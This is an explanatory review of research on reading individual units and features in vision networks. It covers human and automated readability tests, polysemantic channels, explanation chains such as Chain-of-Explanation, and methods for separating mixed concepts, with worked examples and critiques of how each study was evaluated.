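For the invented channel split 60 to 40 between clocks and cauliflowers, the nine references will usually show both. If one of the new photographs shows a cauliflower, the participant only has to notice that some references show cauliflowers too. They can answer correctly without working out what the channel detects, or even realising that it detects two things.

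To see how little mixing could affect the score, imagine a participant who recognises every concept. They choose correctly if at least one strong reference shows the same concept as the correct photograph, and guess otherwise. Their expected accuracy would be:

| Concepts in the channel | One strong reference | Nine strong references |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 100% |
| Two, split 60 to 40 | 76% | more than 99% |
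| Two, split 90 to 10 | 91% | 98% |
| Five, equally common | 60% | 93% |

With nine references, people would score 93% even on a channel with five unrelated but recognisable concepts. They average about 80% on real units, so references that lack a matching concept can't explain most of the errors. Either many units respond to patterns that people don't recognise, or mixed references confuse people who expect all nine images to share one pattern. Borowski and colleagues saw signs of both. The hardest channels seemed to have diverse references, features that matched no human concept, or conflicting clues about which similarity mattered. The researchers were also often surprised that participants had found the right answer at all.

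People scored 73% with one photograph, close to the 76% in the table. This isn't evidence that the channels were mixed, because people would make mistakes on pure channels too. For example, a single photograph of a terrier on a lawn doesn't show whether a channel detects dogs, fur or grass.

Participants can also succeed by elimination. If the weak references show monkeys and one of the new photographs does too, the other photograph is probably the answer, whatever the channel detects. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps by replacing the strong references with images from the middle of each unit's activation range. These images carry almost no information about the unit, so accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

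This matters for comparisons between networks. Zimmermann and colleagues had measured 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, which leaves about 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for the transformer, and conclude that the order reverses. However, subtraction is not the only reasonable correction. Suppose people truly understand a unit in a fraction r of trials and otherwise rely on elimination, which succeeds at the baseline rate b. Then

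score = r + (1 − r)b

and r is about 57% for both networks. A difference of three points on this task therefore says little about which network is easier to read. A large benefit from scale should still have been visible in the nine-network study, unless elimination happened to work much less well on the larger networks.

### Harder pairs

The scores so far come from photographs at the very extremes of a unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks, ResNet-50 and its CLIP counterpart, using the same references but less extreme pairs, drawn from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation. With photographs as references, accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile, and almost every unit became harder to read as the pairs became less extreme. With synthetic references, accuracy was already close to chance at the 99th percentile. Units that people read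 well on the easy pairs did not necessarily remain readable on the harder ones.

One possible reason is that a unit responds to different concepts at different strengths. Oikarinen and Weng studied a channel that responds to both snow and dogs. Someone who sees nine reference images that all show snow can't tell from them that a dog will activate this channel more than a teapot will.

Zimmermann and colleagues considered this possibility and argued that if units behaved differently at different strengths, their activations should form separate peaks. They found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. But two concepts can also produce a single peak. This happens when they are equally common and their activations follow bell curves of the same width, with centres no more than two standard deviations apart. A rare second concept might not show up in the overall distribution wherever its activations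 lay.

The drop doesn't show that the units are mixed either. Counting down from its strongest activations, even a perfect detector for one ImageNet class runs out of matching images well before the 99th percentile, so the references would help little with these pairs.

A person who can predict only a channel's most extreme responses understands only a small part of what it does, because most of its effect on the network comes from weaker responses.

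### Replacing the human judges

Testing people is expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the task. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes a move from human participants to a version run by computer. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed this idea into the Machine Interpretability Score. Their program uses DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of how similar two images are. For a new photograph q, it calculates

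m(q) = average similarity to the strong references − average similarity to the weak references

and converts the difference between the two photographs into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = σ(α[m(q⁺) − m(q⁻)])

Here q⁺ is the strongly activating photograph and q⁻ is the weakly activating one. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α is a constant the researchers fitted using 5% of the units people had already judged. A unit's score is its average p over 20 trials.

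The score correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units. Human accuracy on each unit was measured from only about 30 answers, and the researchers estimated that the resulting noise would limit even an ideal predictor to a correlation of 0.82. They then tested the score's predictions on new units, picking the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring ones in each of two networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The 236 new participants did much better on the highest-scoring units than on the lowest-scoring ones.

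The researchers used this score to compare all the units in 835 networks, more than 70 million of them. The network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have less readable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. Most of the difference between networks came from their least readable units. In the networks with the widest spread, some units formed a separate group with scores just above 0.5, where the program was barely better than guessing.

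The larger sample also revealed a pattern across layers that had mostly gone undetected in the human study. Scores started high, dipped in the first fifth of the network, rose steadily and fell again in the last tenth. In convolutional and linear layers, units were more readable when the layer was wider. Superposition could explain this, but the researchers caution that the cause may be something correlated with width, such as depth.

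The researchers tracked one ResNet-50 during training. Its average readability score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training images, then declined while the network's accuracy improved. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, and later replaces them with complex ones that people find harder to recognise. If so, a unit can become less readable without taking on a second concept.

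The program is more sensitive to mixing than the ideal participant in the table, because it averages over all the references instead of looking for one match. Suppose the similarity between two images is 0.8 if they show the same concept and 0.2 if they don't. For a pure clock channel, a photograph of a clock has an m of 0.6. For the 60/40 channel, m falls to 0.36 for a clock and 0.24 for a cauliflower. Both are still positive, so the program would usually choose correctly, but with less confidence. Its confidence would also be lower for CLIP's Spider-Man unit, because that unit's strongest images look very different from one another, so a channel can score low whether it responds to one concept or several.

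*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a vision-language model to judge whether a neuron's top images share one visual feature or show several unrelated ones. Under its instructions, different objects can still count as one feature if, for example, all of them are striped. This test is closer to the definition of polysemanticity than a forced choice is, but it does not show whether a person could read the neuron.

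### Units against learned directions

All the experiments with single units assume that the network's features align with individual units. Zimmermann and colleagues state this assumption in their 2023 study and argue that it can't be entirely wrong, because people score better than chance. *Network Dissection* (2017) had already provided some support by rotating the 256 channels of a layer in AlexNet, so that each new axis was a random mixture of the old ones. The further the rotation went, the fewer axes matched a concept. Channels therefore match concepts better than random directions do, but other directions may match them better still.

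Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared units with learned directions in three experiments with 481 participants. They started with 80 units from ResNet-50 and 80 from VGG16. For each unit, they took the 300 images that activated it most and recorded the activations of every channel in its layer. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate these activations as sums of ten directions:

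A ≈ ZDᵀ

A holds the activations, each column of D is a direction, and Z records how much of each direction is present in each image. The entries of Z and D cannot be negative. The researchers kept the one direction out of ten that was most often the strongest across the 300 images. One group of participants did the forced-choice task with images selected using the units, and another with images selected using the directions.

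| Experiment | Single units | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, elimination made harder | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, elimination made harder | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Colin and colleagues made elimination harder by choosing weak references from the same or related ImageNet classes as the strong ones, so participants could no longer succeed just by noticing that the channel did not respond to monkeys. The researchers believe this only partly solved the problem, but the advantage of directions in ResNet-50 grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points. In both networks, people read directions better in deeper layers, while the trend for single units was weaker and not significant.

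People did about equally well on ResNet-50 and VGG16 when tested with single units, but better on ResNet-50 when tested with directions. ResNet-50's directions were spread over more channels than VGG16's, which Colin and colleagues interpret as a sign of greater superposition. If so, testing single units puts networks with more superposition at a disadvantage, which could have hidden differences among the nine networks in the 2023 study.

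Automatic comparisons have given mixed results. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) reports that in the 2023 work on computer-run tests, combinations of units were more interpretable on average than single units. But Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found no systematic improvement over the original layers when they applied their score to sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions and describe each activation with only a few of them. They called this analysis exploratory. It also used a different method of finding directions from the human experiments, and an automatic score instead of human judges, so either difference could explain why the results disagree.

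### Is mixing the cause?

None of these experiments isolates polysemanticity as the reason people misread units. The 2024 comparison comes closest because it matched each unit with a direction from the same layer and checked that the directions affected the network's output at least as much as the units did. The difference of 4 to 9 points is consistent with directions separating mixed concepts, but it could have other causes.

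A direction can be easier to read than a single channel just because it combines evidence from several. Suppose five channels each respond to dog heads, but each also reacts to lighting and background in its own way. A weighted sum of the five would detect dog heads more cleanly than any one of them, even though none of the five carries a second concept. The method of selecting directions could also make the task easier. For the 60/40 channel, it would probably keep the clock direction and drop the cauliflower one. Participants would then do better partly because they had less to read, and the study would not test whether they could read the cauliflower direction.

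To separate these explanations, Colin and colleagues would have had to sort the units into pure and mixed ones before testing people. If mixing causes the errors, switching to directions should help a lot with the mixed units and very little with the pure ones. They reported only the average gain for each network and how readability varied with depth.

Their 2026 study shows that people can still struggle with directions that are each supposed to represent one concept. It used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers, and it replaced the forced choice with two tasks that participants couldn't solve by elimination. Participants either clicked where they expected a feature to respond in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

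On a scale where chance is 50, clicks scored 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images. Four foundation models of similar size, which learn from very large datasets for general use, scored between 71 and 80. People's descriptions of these models' features also agreed less with each other. If the autoencoders did isolate single concepts, something other than mixed concepts must explain these differences. The models that did best had features that responded to small, well-defined regions, which give people a clearer idea of what to look at. In the 2023 study of single units, however, the concentration of a unit's activation within the image did not reliably predict how well people could read the unit.

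Colin and colleagues did not independently confirm that their features were monosemantic, and doing so would be difficult. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that standard measures of the quality of such features, including one designed to detect monosemanticity, did not correlate with one another. Asking people whether a feature makes sense is not a safe substitute. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) had 16 students answer this question with "yes", "maybe" or "no" for autoencoder features and neurons. In the 2026 study, however, people were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, even though their scores for clicking and for agreeing with one another were lowest on that model.

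## What happens when many channels are read together in a chain

An explanation chain explains a single prediction by naming the most relevant channels in several layers and joining their labels into a story. If the channels are polysemantic, any of these labels may be wrong for the image, and the more channels a chain names, the more likely it is to contain an error. Some systems deal with this by having a language model choose, for each channel, the meaning that best fits the image. People rate the resulting stories highly, but a meaning chosen this way will fit the image even if the channel detected something else.

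### Building a chain

A network like ResNet-152 has too many layers to describe one by one, so Yu and colleagues use only the outputs of its four stages, which they call layers 1 to 4. A program scores every channel in these layers by its relevance to the prediction and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Each of these channels gets a label, and a person or a language model combines the labels into a text that runs from the earliest layer to the last.

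Yu and colleagues keep about three channels per layer on average. Under their published formula, any channel with more than 0.1% of the top channel's relevance would qualify, but every channel in their printed examples has at least 70%, so the cut-off they actually used seems to be much stricter.

These relevance values are relative to the top channel in each layer, which always has a value of 1.0, so a channel at 1.0 in layer 1 did not necessarily matter as much as a channel at 1.0 in layer 4. The values also don't show how much of a layer's total relevance the named channels hold. If hundreds of channels each contributed a little, the top three might account for only a small part of the decision.

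### Twelve labels at once

A chain with three channels in each of four layers has twelve labels. If each channel has two possible readings, the chain has 2¹², or 4,096, joint readings. Only one of these correctly names what every channel responded to in a given image.

Even fairly reliable labels seldom produce a chain without errors:

| Chance that each label is right | Chance that all twelve are right | Average number of wrong labels |
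|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2% | 4.8 |
| 80% | 7% | 2.4 |
| 90% | 28% | 1.2 |
| 95% | 54% | 0.6 |
| 99% | 89% | 0.1 |

The first row applies to twelve channels like the invented one that fires for clocks 60% of the time and cauliflowers 40% of the time, if each channel is always labeled with its more common concept. Some chains are longer, and one printed example, for a photograph of a black-and-tan coonhound, names 15 channels. At 90% accuracy per label, the chance that all 15 are right is 21%.

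A chain with one wrong label can still be useful, especially if the mistake concerns a minor detail. But the reader doesn't know which label is wrong, and a mistake about the most relevant channel in the last layer could change the whole explanation.

Combining the labels is hard even when none is plainly wrong. *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025) points out that readers of concept-based explanations have to mentally combine several incomplete descriptions, giving each the right weight. Its example is a concept for roundness that responds to all round shapes but most strongly to circles. The top images would suggest the label "circle", which is slightly too narrow. A reader who combines a dozen such labels has to deal with a small error in each.

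### When neighbouring channels narrow the readings

The figures in the table assume that the labels are independent, so that what one channel detected gives no information about the others. In a real network, the readings are often linked. If all twelve channels switched between their two meanings together, there would be two joint readings instead of 4,096. Errors can be linked too. With 90% accuracy per label, as many as 90% of chains could be entirely right, if all the errors fell in the same tenth of the chains. But there are also enough errors to put at least one in every chain, in which case none would be entirely right.

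Olah and colleagues found a channel in a middle layer of InceptionV1 that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no pure car detector. Instead, the car signal spreads over several channels that mainly seem to detect dogs. Someone who read those channels alone would label them "dog", and a chain for a photograph of a car would contain a series of "dog" labels. Reading them together with the car detector in the layer below shows that they are carrying the car signal in this image.

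Hesse and colleagues test whether a channel is polysemantic by checking whether it draws on different lower channels for different classes. *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses connections as well as activations to interpret the features of a transcoder, a model trained to approximate part of a transformer by expressing that part's output as a sum of a few features. The strength of a link between two features is the lower feature's activation multiplied by a number that depends only on the weights and is therefore the same for every input.

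The labels of neighbouring channels are a much weaker guide to what a channel responds to than its connections to those channels. Suppose a labeller mistakenly calls a lower channel "leaves". The label "cauliflower" will then seem natural for a channel above it that responds to clocks and cauliflowers, and that may lead to "vegetable" in the next layer. These labels agree because the labeller chose each one to fit the last. A coherent chain is good evidence for its labels only if they were chosen separately or the connections between the channels support them.

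### How Chain-of-Explanation chooses its words

Chain-of-Explanation, a system Yu and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, chooses a separate reading for each image. It starts with GPT-4o's list of concept atoms for each channel. The system needs to make these lists only once per network, and making them for the ImageNet validation set took nine hours and cost $70.

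To explain a new prediction, the system first selects the relevant channels. A vision-language model writes a caption for the image, and a language model then acts as a filter, choosing one atom for each channel:

chosen atom = z(atoms of the channel, caption of the image)

In this formula, z is the language model. Its inputs don't include where in the image the channel fired or the frequency of each atom. The filter could choose "burger" for the channel that GPT-4o described mostly as "blue", "shark" and "water" if the caption mentioned a burger, even though that word described only a few of the patches.

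Another language model writes the explanation. It receives the chosen atoms, their relevance values, the caption, the network's prediction and the true label. It is instructed to decide whether the prediction was correct and then explain why, going through the channels in order. It also receives two example answers, one for a correct prediction and one for an incorrect one. Each explanation takes about 20 seconds and costs one cent.

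In one example, the network mistook a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, for a mosquito net. The explanation lists "smooth", "green" and "brown" in layer 1, "water", "fish" and "mesh" in layer 2, "fish" and "green" in layer 3, and "net", "baby" and "hexagon" in layer 4. It attributes the mistake to the presence of a net. This account is plausible, and a heat map of important pixels could not have provided it in words. However, the explanation does not use "baby", and it treats "green" as possibly the colour of the net.

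### Scores out of six

GPT-4o scored explanations for 500 images, 70% of them correctly classified. People scored explanations for 100 of the same images, with three raters for each. Both awarded up to two points each for accuracy, completeness and ease of understanding:

| Version | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with hand-written descriptions from MILAN's collection | 3.14 | 2.62 |
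| Chain-of-Explanation without the filter | 3.25 | 3.34 |
| Full Chain-of-Explanation | 5.06 | 5.04 |

Yu and colleagues summarise this as an average improvement of 36%, meaning 36% of the six available points. Most of the gain came from the filter, which added 1.81 points with GPT-4o and 1.70 with people. The new descriptions alone added 0.11 with GPT-4o and 0.72 with people. CLIP-Dissect's one-word labels scored 3.31 with GPT-4o, about the same as the unfiltered version.

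GPT-4o had also written the atoms, so it might have favoured explanations that used them well. But the human raters gave the full system almost the same score, so favouritism can't explain the result.

GPT-4o also scored the system in three other settings. When the system handled polysemantic channels, its score rose from 3.48 to 4.92 for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, from 3.12 to 5.04 for photographs of places, and from 4.73 to 5.31 for chest X-rays.

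The X-rays started with the highest score and gained the least. Yu and colleagues attribute the high final score to the small variety of categories, since every image shows a chest. This could also explain the small gain, because if all the images look alike, most of a channel's atoms will fit any of them and the filter will have few to remove.

### What the raters could check

The human raters saw the photograph, the explanations and the scoring criteria. GPT-4o received the same kind of information, along with the prediction and the true label. Neither the raters nor GPT-4o received the channels' top patches, so they could not tell whether a channel described as "fish" responded to fish.

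An explanation earned two points for accuracy if almost everything in it concerned key features, important regions or the background, and nothing was irrelevant. An explanation that mentions fish in a photograph of a fish meets this standard even if no channel in the network detects fish.

An example with piglets shows how this could favour the filtered version. The baseline describes layer-1 channel 88 as a bear running across sand and a dog in a pasture, with a note that this may have little to do with piglets. Chain-of-Explanation labels the same channel "smooth", with a note that this may refer to the piglets' texture. A rater looking at the piglets will naturally prefer "smooth". It may well be the better description, because early layers usually detect simple patterns, but the photograph alone can't confirm that.

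A related problem is that the writer has access to the caption and the true label. Someone could write most of the tench explanation without any information about channels, by knowing that the network mistook a fish for a mosquito net and that the caption mentioned a net. In another example, the network misclassified a gar, a long fish, as a pencil box. The explanation attributes the error to a ruler and a black cap, and the cap comes from the caption.

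If the unfiltered version used the same writing step with the same inputs, this leak doesn't explain why the filter helped so much. The filter changed how well the channel descriptions matched the picture, and closer matches scored higher on the criteria.

A long list of words will often contain one that fits a picture by chance. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked people to check lists of ten concept words against an icon. Even when the lists were random, people found about 1.6 of the ten words in the icon. If each atom had the same 16% chance of fitting an unrelated photograph, a channel with 13 atoms would have at least one that fitted about 90% of the time, and a channel with 18 atoms about 96% of the time. The true numbers for photographs may be quite different, and a channel's atoms are not independent.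 But words like "smooth" and "white" fit many pictures, so a filter could make almost any channel seem relevant.

### One channel, six readings

The printed explanations cover eight photographs, and the same few channels appear in most of them. Their readings vary a great deal:

| Photograph | Layer 1, channel 88 | Layer 2, channel 103 | Layer 3, channel 985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coonhound | curved | grass | green or grass |
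| Tench | smooth | fish | fish |
| White terrier | curved | face | white |
| Stone wall | smooth | edges | texture |
| Space shuttle | smooth | stars | display |
| Steel arch bridge | orange | yellow | not named |
| Gar | orange | not named | not named |
| Piglets | smooth | not named | grid |

Channel 103 has a different reading in each of the six photographs where it appears. (The terrier explanation comes from a page that hid the method's name from the raters, so it may belong to the unfiltered version.) For the shuttle, the reading is "stars", which the explanation connects with space, even though it also places the shuttle in an indoor display, where stars are unlikely to be visible. The filter seems to have selected a word associated with shuttles instead of something in the photograph.

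The readings of four other channels in layer 2 change together. For the piglets, channels 24, 26, 391 and 506 are all read as "animal". For the stone wall, channels 24 and 391 are read as "rocks", channel 26 as "stone" and channel 506 as "wall". Four channels are very unlikely to each combine animals with masonry by coincidence. They may instead respond to something that piglets and boulders share, such as rounded lumps with shadows between them, in which case neither "animal" nor "rocks" is a good label.

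If a channel is polysemantic, its correct label changes from image to image, so a filter that gives it different labels may be working correctly. The filter is also supposed to choose from the channel's own atoms, so "fish" and "stars" should both appear in GPT-4o's labels for channel 103's top patches. But an atom can come from just one of 15 patches, and the system provides no evidence that the chosen atom is what activated the channel in this image, so the filter may be describing the image instead of the channel.

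Three inexpensive tests could distinguish these possibilities. One is to cover the fish in the tench photograph and measure channel 103 again. If its activation barely changes, "fish" was the wrong reading. Another is to give the filter the right channels but the caption of a different photograph. If "fish" becomes "stars", the caption determined the label. A third is to keep the right caption and replace the channels with random ones. If raters still gave the explanations about five points, we could not use their scores to judge whether the explanations depended on the network. At one cent per explanation, generating random-channel explanations for all 500 images in the evaluation would cost about $5, plus the cost of scoring.

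### Which channels matter and what they mean

Yu and colleagues say they left faithfulness out of the scoring because they select channels with existing methods for finding the important parts of a network. Their explanations should therefore be as faithful as those methods.

A relevance score measures only how much a channel matters to a prediction, so it can be correct even if the channel's label is wrong, as with the woodpecker's "red spot" channel. Channel 103 would still score 0.81 for the mosquito-net prediction if its label were "burger".

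Yu and colleagues use a language model to infer the logical relationships between concepts in different layers. When the tench explanation names "fish" in layer 2 and again in layer 3, a reader will probably assume that one channel passed the information to the other, but the network may have no strong connection between them. The underlying relevance method can calculate such connections, as Achtibat and colleagues did for their bee-eater, but readers benefit only if the explanation uses the results.

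For an explanation to inherit faithfulness, the selection method must also be faithful. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) argue that concept explanations added after training are not always faithful, and they propose a model designed to make each concept's contribution traceable.

Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, go further and look for a set of units that provably guarantees the prediction. They work with one layer, the last before the output, where each class score is a weighted sum of the units. Suppose the network predicts "dog" over "cat", and dog's lead is

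lead = 2h₁ + h₂ − h₃

with activations h₁ = 0.9, h₂ = 0.8 and h₃ = 0.1. The lead is 2.5. If we fix the first unit at 0.9 and let the other two take any value between 0 and 1, the lead can fall to 1.8 + 0 − 1 = 0.8 but no lower. The first unit is therefore enough to guarantee "dog".

Fixing the second and third units is also enough, because the lead is then at least 0 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Neither unit is enough alone, so the prediction has two minimal explanations with no unit in common. Hoarau and colleagues note that which one the search finds depends on the order in which it tries to remove units. The proof also requires activations with a known upper limit, which an ordinary ReLU layer doesn't have.

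A concept here is whatever information activates a unit, whether or not a person could name it, so the guarantee holds for both polysemantic and pure units. The method projects the selected units back onto the image as a heat map, which can show where the evidence was, but a person still has to work out what each unit detected there.

### Passing on a spread of concepts

A chain can include several meanings for each channel. In *ConceptFlow*, Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025) give each filter a score for every concept on a fixed list and track how these scores relate from one layer to the next. They tested this on two small networks. For the first, which classifies handwritten digits as odd or even, they used 21 concepts, from strokes to whole digits. For the second, which classifies animals as carnivores or herbivores, they used 49, from colours to species.

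For every filter, a program makes an image of the pattern that the filter has learned and overlays it on the photograph. It runs the result through the network, and a final module scores each concept. The scores for a filter add up to 1. The program repeats this for many photographs and calculates how closely the score for concept i in one filter tracks the score for concept j in a filter of the next layer. If ρᵢⱼ is this rank correlation, then, apart from a tiny constant,

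Tᵢⱼ = |ρᵢⱼ| / Σₜ |ρᵢₜ|

Mu and colleagues interpret Tᵢⱼ as the probability that concept i in the first filter leads to concept j in the second.

Suppose the values of T from "digits" to "clock" and "cauliflower" are 0.8 and 0.2, and those from "leaves" are 0.3 and 0.7. If the lower filter is 90% "digits" and 10% "leaves", the upper one gets

clock: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

and "cauliflower" gets the remaining 0.25. A reader can see that "clock" is likely but not certain, which a single label would hide. For the digit 7, Mu and colleagues found that vertical strokes and curves led to cornered shapes, which led to the digit itself.

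However, the scores may reflect the content of the photograph rather than what each filter detects. They come from the end of the network, after every layer has processed the whole photograph with the overlay. If a photograph shows a seal, the score for "seal" may be high for every filter because the network recognises the seal. The scores for concepts assigned to filters in neighbouring layers could then rise and fall together even if the filters were not connected.

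Another problem is that the formula ignores the sign of the correlation. Because the scores add up to 1, a higher score for "digit 7" has to lower the scores of other concepts. The formula would therefore count a strong negative correlation between "digit 3" and "digit 7" as a link from one to the other, even though one score merely falls as the other rises.

Mu and colleagues state that faithfulness is guaranteed because they keep only links between concepts with high scores in both filters. This guarantee follows from how they select the links and would hold even if the scores were wrong.

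They also tested the method by removing connections from the networks. In the digit network, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, when they removed nearly 30% of connections, chosen because they carried conceptual links. When they instead removed connections without such links, accuracy was still about 60% after nearly 95% were gone. The method therefore found connections that the digit network needs, though this doesn't show that the concepts attached to them are correct.

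The result for the animal network was less clear. Removing conceptual links reduced its accuracy to as little as 40%, which Mu and colleagues consider worse than guessing and a sign that essential meaning was lost. But a broken network that always output the smaller class would also score 40%, because the test images are split 60/40 between two classes.

The networks had only three and five layers, and people had to list and annotate the concepts in advance. Two neighbouring layers with 64 filters each already produce more than four thousand tables of links, which Mu and colleagues group into typical patterns before looking at them. Keeping all of a filter's possible meanings avoids choosing one too early, but it leaves far more for a person to read.

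### Links tested in the network

Some recent methods calculate the links between layers instead of leaving them to a language model. An earlier one, *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024), connected clusters of activations. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, connect individual channels. They set a channel to zero, measure how much each channel in the next layer drops for the image in question, and keep the strong effects. They then require the two channels to share enough of their top images:

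overlap = shared top images / top images of the lower channel

The method starts with the channels that respond unusually strongly to the image and follows the links from each, producing several chains per image. For a photograph of a scoreboard, it found 17 chains, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock. Separate chains are easier to read than one that mixes all these subjects, although Kwon and colleagues wrote the descriptions by hand.

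Links to polysemantic channels are less likely to pass the overlap rule. Suppose the top 50 images of the clock-and-cauliflower channel show 30 clocks and 20 cauliflowers. A lower channel that responds only to cauliflowers can share at most 20 of its top 50 images with it, for an overlap of 0.40. If the higher channel also responded only to cauliflowers, the overlap could reach 1. The required overlap is the average over all candidates, so links to the rarer concept in a mixed channel are the most likely to disappear.

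Kwon and colleagues treat a strong effect between two channels as potentially spurious if the channels' top images overlap little. In InceptionV1's car circuit, such an effect would be real. The car detector feeds channels whose top images are probably mostly dogs, and the network relies on that link to recognise cars. The overlap rule would tend to remove the link, making the chain simpler but less faithful to the network.

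Chains for transformers increasingly use transcoder features instead of channels. Ding and colleagues trace how CLIP and another transformer recognise abstract ideas in icons, such as anger through a picture of fire. They calculate each link as the lower feature's activation multiplied by the upper feature's sensitivity to it. Their labels depend partly on context, but in a more limited way than in Chain-of-Explanation:

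score of concept j for feature i in image k = Pᵢⱼ × Gⱼₖ

Pᵢⱼ measures how well the feature's activation tracks the concept across a large set of reference images. Gⱼₖ is 1 if the concept appears in image k and 0 otherwise. A feature associated with both "red" and "circle" is labelled only "red" when the icon contains no circle.

With this method, the image can rule out a concept, but it can't move a weakly associated concept ahead of a strongly associated one that is also present. If channel 103 had fixed scores like these, "stars" could not become its main reading for the shuttle unless the picture contained stars. But because the method only chooses labels that match the picture, a match isn't evidence that the label is right. Ding and colleagues report that interventions on the intermediate features confirm their role in recognising abstract concepts. This is better evidence than a readable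 story, but like removing connections in *ConceptFlow*, it mainly tests whether a feature matters.

*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests explanations by covering the parts of an image that an explanation identifies as important and measuring how the model's output changes. Measuring the change in a single channel instead would test that channel's label.

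Researchers can also test an explanation by changing the input and checking whether the explanation accounts for the effect. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) did this with eight models that write their own explanations. On a set of questions about photographs, the models scored between 0.28 and 0.32 when they explained an answer after giving it, and between 0.17 and 0.22 when they reasoned in writing first. A simpler consistency measure gave every model more than 0.92 on the same questions, so it varied too little to tell good explanations from bad ones. Chain-of-Explanation instead uses one model to explain another, but researchers could test its explanations in a similar way. If we removed the net from the tench photograph and the network still answered "mosquito net", the explanation would be wrong.

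Even if the links in a chain are calculated perfectly, the explanation depends on the units they connect. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes its transcoder features as monosemantic and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from a graph of the links between features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), which uses a related kind of transcoder, warns that such graphs cannot show concepts that the transcoder has omitted or merged. If one feature stands for both clocks and cauliflowers, the graph has a single node for both, and no calculation of the links can separate them.

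## What happens when the mixed concepts are separated

Researchers have tried to separate mixed concepts by sorting the images that activate a channel, splitting the channel inside the network, or replacing channels with directions learned from the whole layer. The resulting image groups, channels and directions are usually more uniform than the original channels, and people find them easier to interpret one at a time. None of these experiments tested whether people also understand a whole prediction better.

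### Sorting a channel's images by what drives them

A channel that responds to both clocks and cauliflowers should draw on different lower channels in each case. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) use this difference to sort a channel's top images. For each image, they calculate the relevance R of every channel in the layer below to the channel's activation, multiplying activation by sensitivity as Hesse and colleagues do. While the channel is active, its value is a weighted sum of its inputs, so R is the lower channel's activation times the weight that connects the two. The full list of R values shows how much each lower channel contributed to the activation.

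The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the 100 ImageNet images that activate the channel most.
2. Calculate the list of R values for each image.
3. Sort the lists into groups with K-means, usually two groups.
4. Treat the centre of each group as a "virtual neuron". For a new image, calculate R and choose the nearest centre.

The last step could be useful in explanation chains because it picks a channel's meaning from the channel's own inputs, rather than from a caption as Chain-of-Explanation's filter does. If the caption mentioned a cauliflower but the channel had fired for a clock behind it, the R values should point to the clock.

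Dreyer and colleagues applied the method to the next-to-last layer of three ResNets. In ResNet-50, it separated one channel's images of printed letters from those of orcas, and another channel's images of badgers from those of ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. To evaluate the groups, they cropped each image to the region responsible for the channel's activation and compared the crops' CLIP embeddings. In a good grouping, embeddings are close together within each group and far apart between groups.

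By this measure, Dreyer and colleagues' method separated the images better than an older method that sorts them by the layer's activations. Its groups were almost as good as those from sorting the crops directly with DINOv2, a large image model. Their method beat the older one on all three networks and with two to five groups. They call the improvement significant and show it in charts, but don't state its size in the text.

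Activations work less well than R values because they reflect everything in the image. One channel responded to vegetation on the horizon, but its top images also contained aeroplanes or boats. These objects made the activations look different even though the channel was responding to the same thing. The R values largely exclude such objects because they measure only what contributes to the channel's response.

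The method does not always separate concepts correctly. One channel seemed to carry three concepts, which two groups could not separate. In another channel, photographs of lacewing insects had such similar R values that they distorted the grouping.

CLIP's groupings are also an imperfect standard. One channel seemed to respond to triangular shapes, including dogs' ears and parts of toy windmills. CLIP put the dogs and windmills in separate groups, although they probably share one concept in the network, so a method that correctly kept them together would score lower. Sorting by inputs may therefore help with properties that have no name, because two kinds of object that drive a channel through the same lower channels are less likely to represent separate concepts.

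In ResNet-50, separating the mixed concepts into groups brought a large improvement for a few hundred of the 2,048 channels. Dreyer and colleagues consider most of the other channels fairly monosemantic. They did not test the groups on people.

### Splitting a channel inside the network

Virtual neurons exist only in the analysis, so standard tools such as feature visualisation are difficult or impossible to apply to them. Hesse and colleagues raise this objection and instead split the channel in the network itself.

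The first step is to find channels worth splitting. A channel counts as relevant to a class if it supplies more than 3% of the layer's total relevance in at least 75% of the class's training images. A channel relevant to two classes is γ-polysemantic if the lower-layer channels it draws on for each class have a cosine similarity below γ. Channel 1660 just qualifies, with a similarity of 0.47 and γ set at 0.5.

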